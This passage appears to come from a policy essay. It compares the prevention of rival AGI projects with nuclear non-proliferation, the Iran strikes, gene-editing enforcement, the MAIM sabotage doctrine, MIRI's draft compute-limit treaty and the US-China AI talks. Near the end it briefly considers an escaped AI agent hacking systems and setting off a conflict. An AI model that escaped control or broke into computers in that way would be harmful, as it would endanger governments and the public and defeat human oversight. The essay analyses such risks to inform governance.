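An attack can destroy years of work and still bring the weapon closer. Suppose a half-hearted programme is ten years from success, and a raid destroys three years' work. The programme now needs thirteen years at its old pace, but only six and a half if the raid frightens the government into doubling its effort.

A bombed programme does not always recover. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria did not rebuild it. Syria had depended on North Korean help, while Iraq had thousands of its own people to put to work. The leading AI developers are like Iraq in this respect, because bombing a data centre would leave their engineers and methods intact.

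Iran is the current test of whether force can stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. American officials said the attacks had set the programme back by about two years, while a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their aims included changing its government and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon.

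The attacks wrecked most of the facilities the inspectors knew about. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the main exception, a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

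The inspectors have also lost track of the uranium. Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, compared with the 90% a bomb needs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of the useful isotope, uranium-235, is enough for one bomb. The stockpile contained about 264 kg of it, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

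The IAEA's report of 13 November, which Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) prints in Persian, describes how inspections in Iran broke down. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety at the end of June 2025, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation a few days later. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume. Iran declared that agreement over in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's stockpile. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News reports that they have had no access to other facilities. That month the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

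Iran shows little sign of giving way. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 1 December, Qatar was still trying to revive US-Iran talks after months of deadlock (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*).

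It is too early to say whether the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely. As Tabnak stresses, the IAEA's report does not prove that Iran has diverted any uranium to weapons. But the attacks, for all the damage they did, left the attackers knowing a good deal less about Iran's nuclear programme. A government that bombed a rival's data centres might likewise lose track of the surviving chips, because the rival would probably move them somewhere harder to find.

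### The treaty that mostly worked

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today it has nine, although about thirty countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes under American pressure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA keep track of their nuclear material. In return they got help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty let the first developers keep their weapons, which is one reason it was easier for them to accept than the Baruch Plan.

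In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to correct for the sceptics' objection that countries sign when they don't want a bomb anyway. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the main effect of sanctions is to deter governments that depend on trade with the United States from ever starting a programme. Sanctions seem to fail because we mostly see them used against governments that have already decided to put up with them.

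Nuclear nonproliferation is the strongest evidence that outsiders can stop later builders for decades, but it has not stopped all of them. India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 test, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Roughly a third of the countries that took an interest in the bomb eventually built one. That counts as a success for nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty with the same record would have failed if a single AGI could act decisively.

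### One scientist and a prison sentence

Gene editing is a closer comparison for a technology that a small team can use. In March 2015, two groups of researchers, writing in *Nature* and *Science*, urged colleagues not to edit human embryos that would become children. An international summit that December said such work would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, He Jiankui of Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV.

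Several foreign scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies. One, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018 and objected privately, but none raised the alarm publicly. These scientists had little to lose by speaking up, so their public silence gives AI laboratories reason to doubt that a rival's employees would warn the world about a reckless project.

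The punishment was more effective than the warning. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. One colleague got two years, and another got a suspended sentence. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In Russia, Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but the health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have implanted any. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it.

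The norm is under some commercial pressure. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, was researching embryo editing and had looked for countries that would allow it. The company says it will not go ahead unless the research shows the method is safe.

The leaders' restraint did not stop the first determined scientist, but governments have apparently deterred others since. They had time to react because his experiment affected only three children, the last born in 2019.

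### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes stopping a dangerous AI project before it is finished. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wrote the paper and call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none tries.

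The sabotage would start small, perhaps with spies inside a laboratory quietly spoiling a training run. If that failed, hackers could attack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They recommend that governments make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

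Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that held back from building AGI would not need one for protection, because it could wreck anyone else's attempt. But it would have to detect the attempt in time, and critics doubt that it could. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A better algorithm could also produce a sudden advance without any new construction that satellites could photograph.

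Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI companies keep secrets badly and that big data centres are hard to hide. Both are true, but spies can raise false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance. If spies raise the alarm about 90% of the real bids and 5% of the other projects, slightly more than half of their alarms will be false.

A government might still act on such an alarm. If a rival's dominance would do it 100 units of harm, and sabotage would prevent that but carry a 10% risk of a war that would do it 200, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid for dominance is above 20%. An alarm that is right about half the time is well above that threshold. A government following this rule would be acting sensibly in its own interests, but about half the projects it attacked would not have been bids for dominance.

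A second objection is that nobody has drawn a clear red line. In a later reply to their critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a sign that a state has gone too far, and argue that deterrence held during the Cold War despite plenty of ambiguity. But AI research becomes automated gradually. Anthropic's own figure for the share of research that AI leads was 26% in August 2026. A government seems unlikely to bomb a data centre because the figure has reached 80%, and by 100% it might be too late to act.

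Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, can make states quick to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, and think it is most likely if a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the alternatives are no safer, since a state that expects to lose everything will attack with or without a doctrine. That is a good reason to agree on the steps of escalation beforehand, but it doesn't make them safe.

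Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The best-known act of cyber-sabotage used Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, to wreck about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. Saboteurs who wanted to hold back an AI project for ten years would have to succeed repeatedly, against engineers who learned from each attack. They would also have to find every project. MAIM is most plausible against a few states with enormous data centres, and least plausible against a developer who needs only a small one.

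### A treaty that counts chips

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants countries to agree on the limits in advance. In November 2025, its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming much more capable, but people could keep using existing systems.

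The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. It sets a lower cap on further training of a finished model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility, where inspectors check what the chips are doing. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. It would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient or helps people evade the inspectors.

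The monitoring threshold and the ban are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. A cluster of sixteen, just small enough to escape monitoring, would do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so it would need about five years to reach the banned amount.

A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or an attack on its facilities. The treaty therefore rests on some of the same threats as MAIM, but everyone would know which acts would trigger them. Scher and colleagues believe their design would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They concede that governments lack the political will, and that new methods of developing AI could weaken the treaty.

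Better methods are a serious problem for a fixed limit on computing power, because they let developers train the same system with less of it. The table assumes that an AI able to act decisively would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. It shows how long it would be before developers could train the same system without breaking the ban, and before 16 chips could train it within a year.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until training fits under the ban | Time until 16 chips can do it in a year |
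|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 15 years |

The first two rates are roughly what pairs of recent models suggest. Governments could lower the limits every year, but they would soon be inspecting ordinary university computers. The ban on research matters more in the long run, since it might move the world from the second row to the third. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't detect a researcher's new idea. The draft relies on laws, interviews and protection for whistle-blowers, which would probably discourage most large companies but miss some individuals.

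Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments. But the treaty has to work before AGI arrives, when that help would not yet be available.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The draft treaty requires the United States and China to act together, and in September 2026 they agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean they are negotiating limits on superintelligence in the usual sense. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

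The channel had no starting date when the White House announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably trigger its use. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it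 can catch up.

Officials have since added promises but few details. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

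The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not describe the guardrails or say when anyone would negotiate them. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

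As of early December, neither the United States nor China had publicly accepted any limit on how capable its AI could become. They were also still competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. An incident channel could stop an escaped AI agent from starting a war between two governments that each blame the other, but it wouldn't stop a developer in either country from building the agent.

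The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, which they agreed on in June 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Within two months they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and five years later they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So the modest start in 2026 does not prove that the talks will fail. But a treaty that takes five years may come too late if training costs keep falling at their recent rate.

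### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A nuclear test is hard to hide, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet one within a week. Data centres are conspicuous too, but a satellite can't distinguish one that is answering customers' questions from an identical one that is training a dangerous model. Nuclear inspection also has gaps, as the missing Isfahan plant shows, but inspectors know what they are looking for and can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. No comparable measurement shows how dangerous a model is.

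Uranium is found in many countries, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips. This gives a few governments great influence over AI development for now. China is working to escape that influence, and Trump defended selling it older chips by saying that "China makes chips too". The bigger difference from nuclear weapons is that physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing power needed to train an AGI. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and eighty years of design work have not made it possible to build one from a few grams.

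A finished AGI could be copied far faster than a nuclear weapon. Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, but they still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. Non-proliferation has always depended on such delays, which give inspectors time to find the plant and diplomats time to apply pressure. Anyone who stole an AGI's parameters, or downloaded published ones, could run it the same day if they had enough chips, so there may be only hours in which to stop them.

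Profit is the hardest difference between AI and nuclear weapons for a treaty to overcome. A power station runs on uranium enriched to about 5%, far below what a bomb needs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries nuclear power while withholding nuclear weapons. AI may not allow that separation, because the same model that runs a company's accounts could also attack a power grid. Governments also want the money. KJZZ reports that Trump promised to keep pushing for new data centres even after voters from both parties had shown their opposition. A country that gave up better AI could lose much of its expected growth, whereas giving up nuclear weapons means losing some security and prestige.

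But a company's desire for profit also gives governments leverage over it. Miller found that the threat of sanctions worked best on countries that depended on American trade. An AI company depends on customers, investors, electricity and a steady supply of chips, so it is easier to pressure than a secret weapons laboratory. Such pressure would be much more useful against a careless company that wants to stay in business than against a government willing to accept poverty, as North Korea's was.
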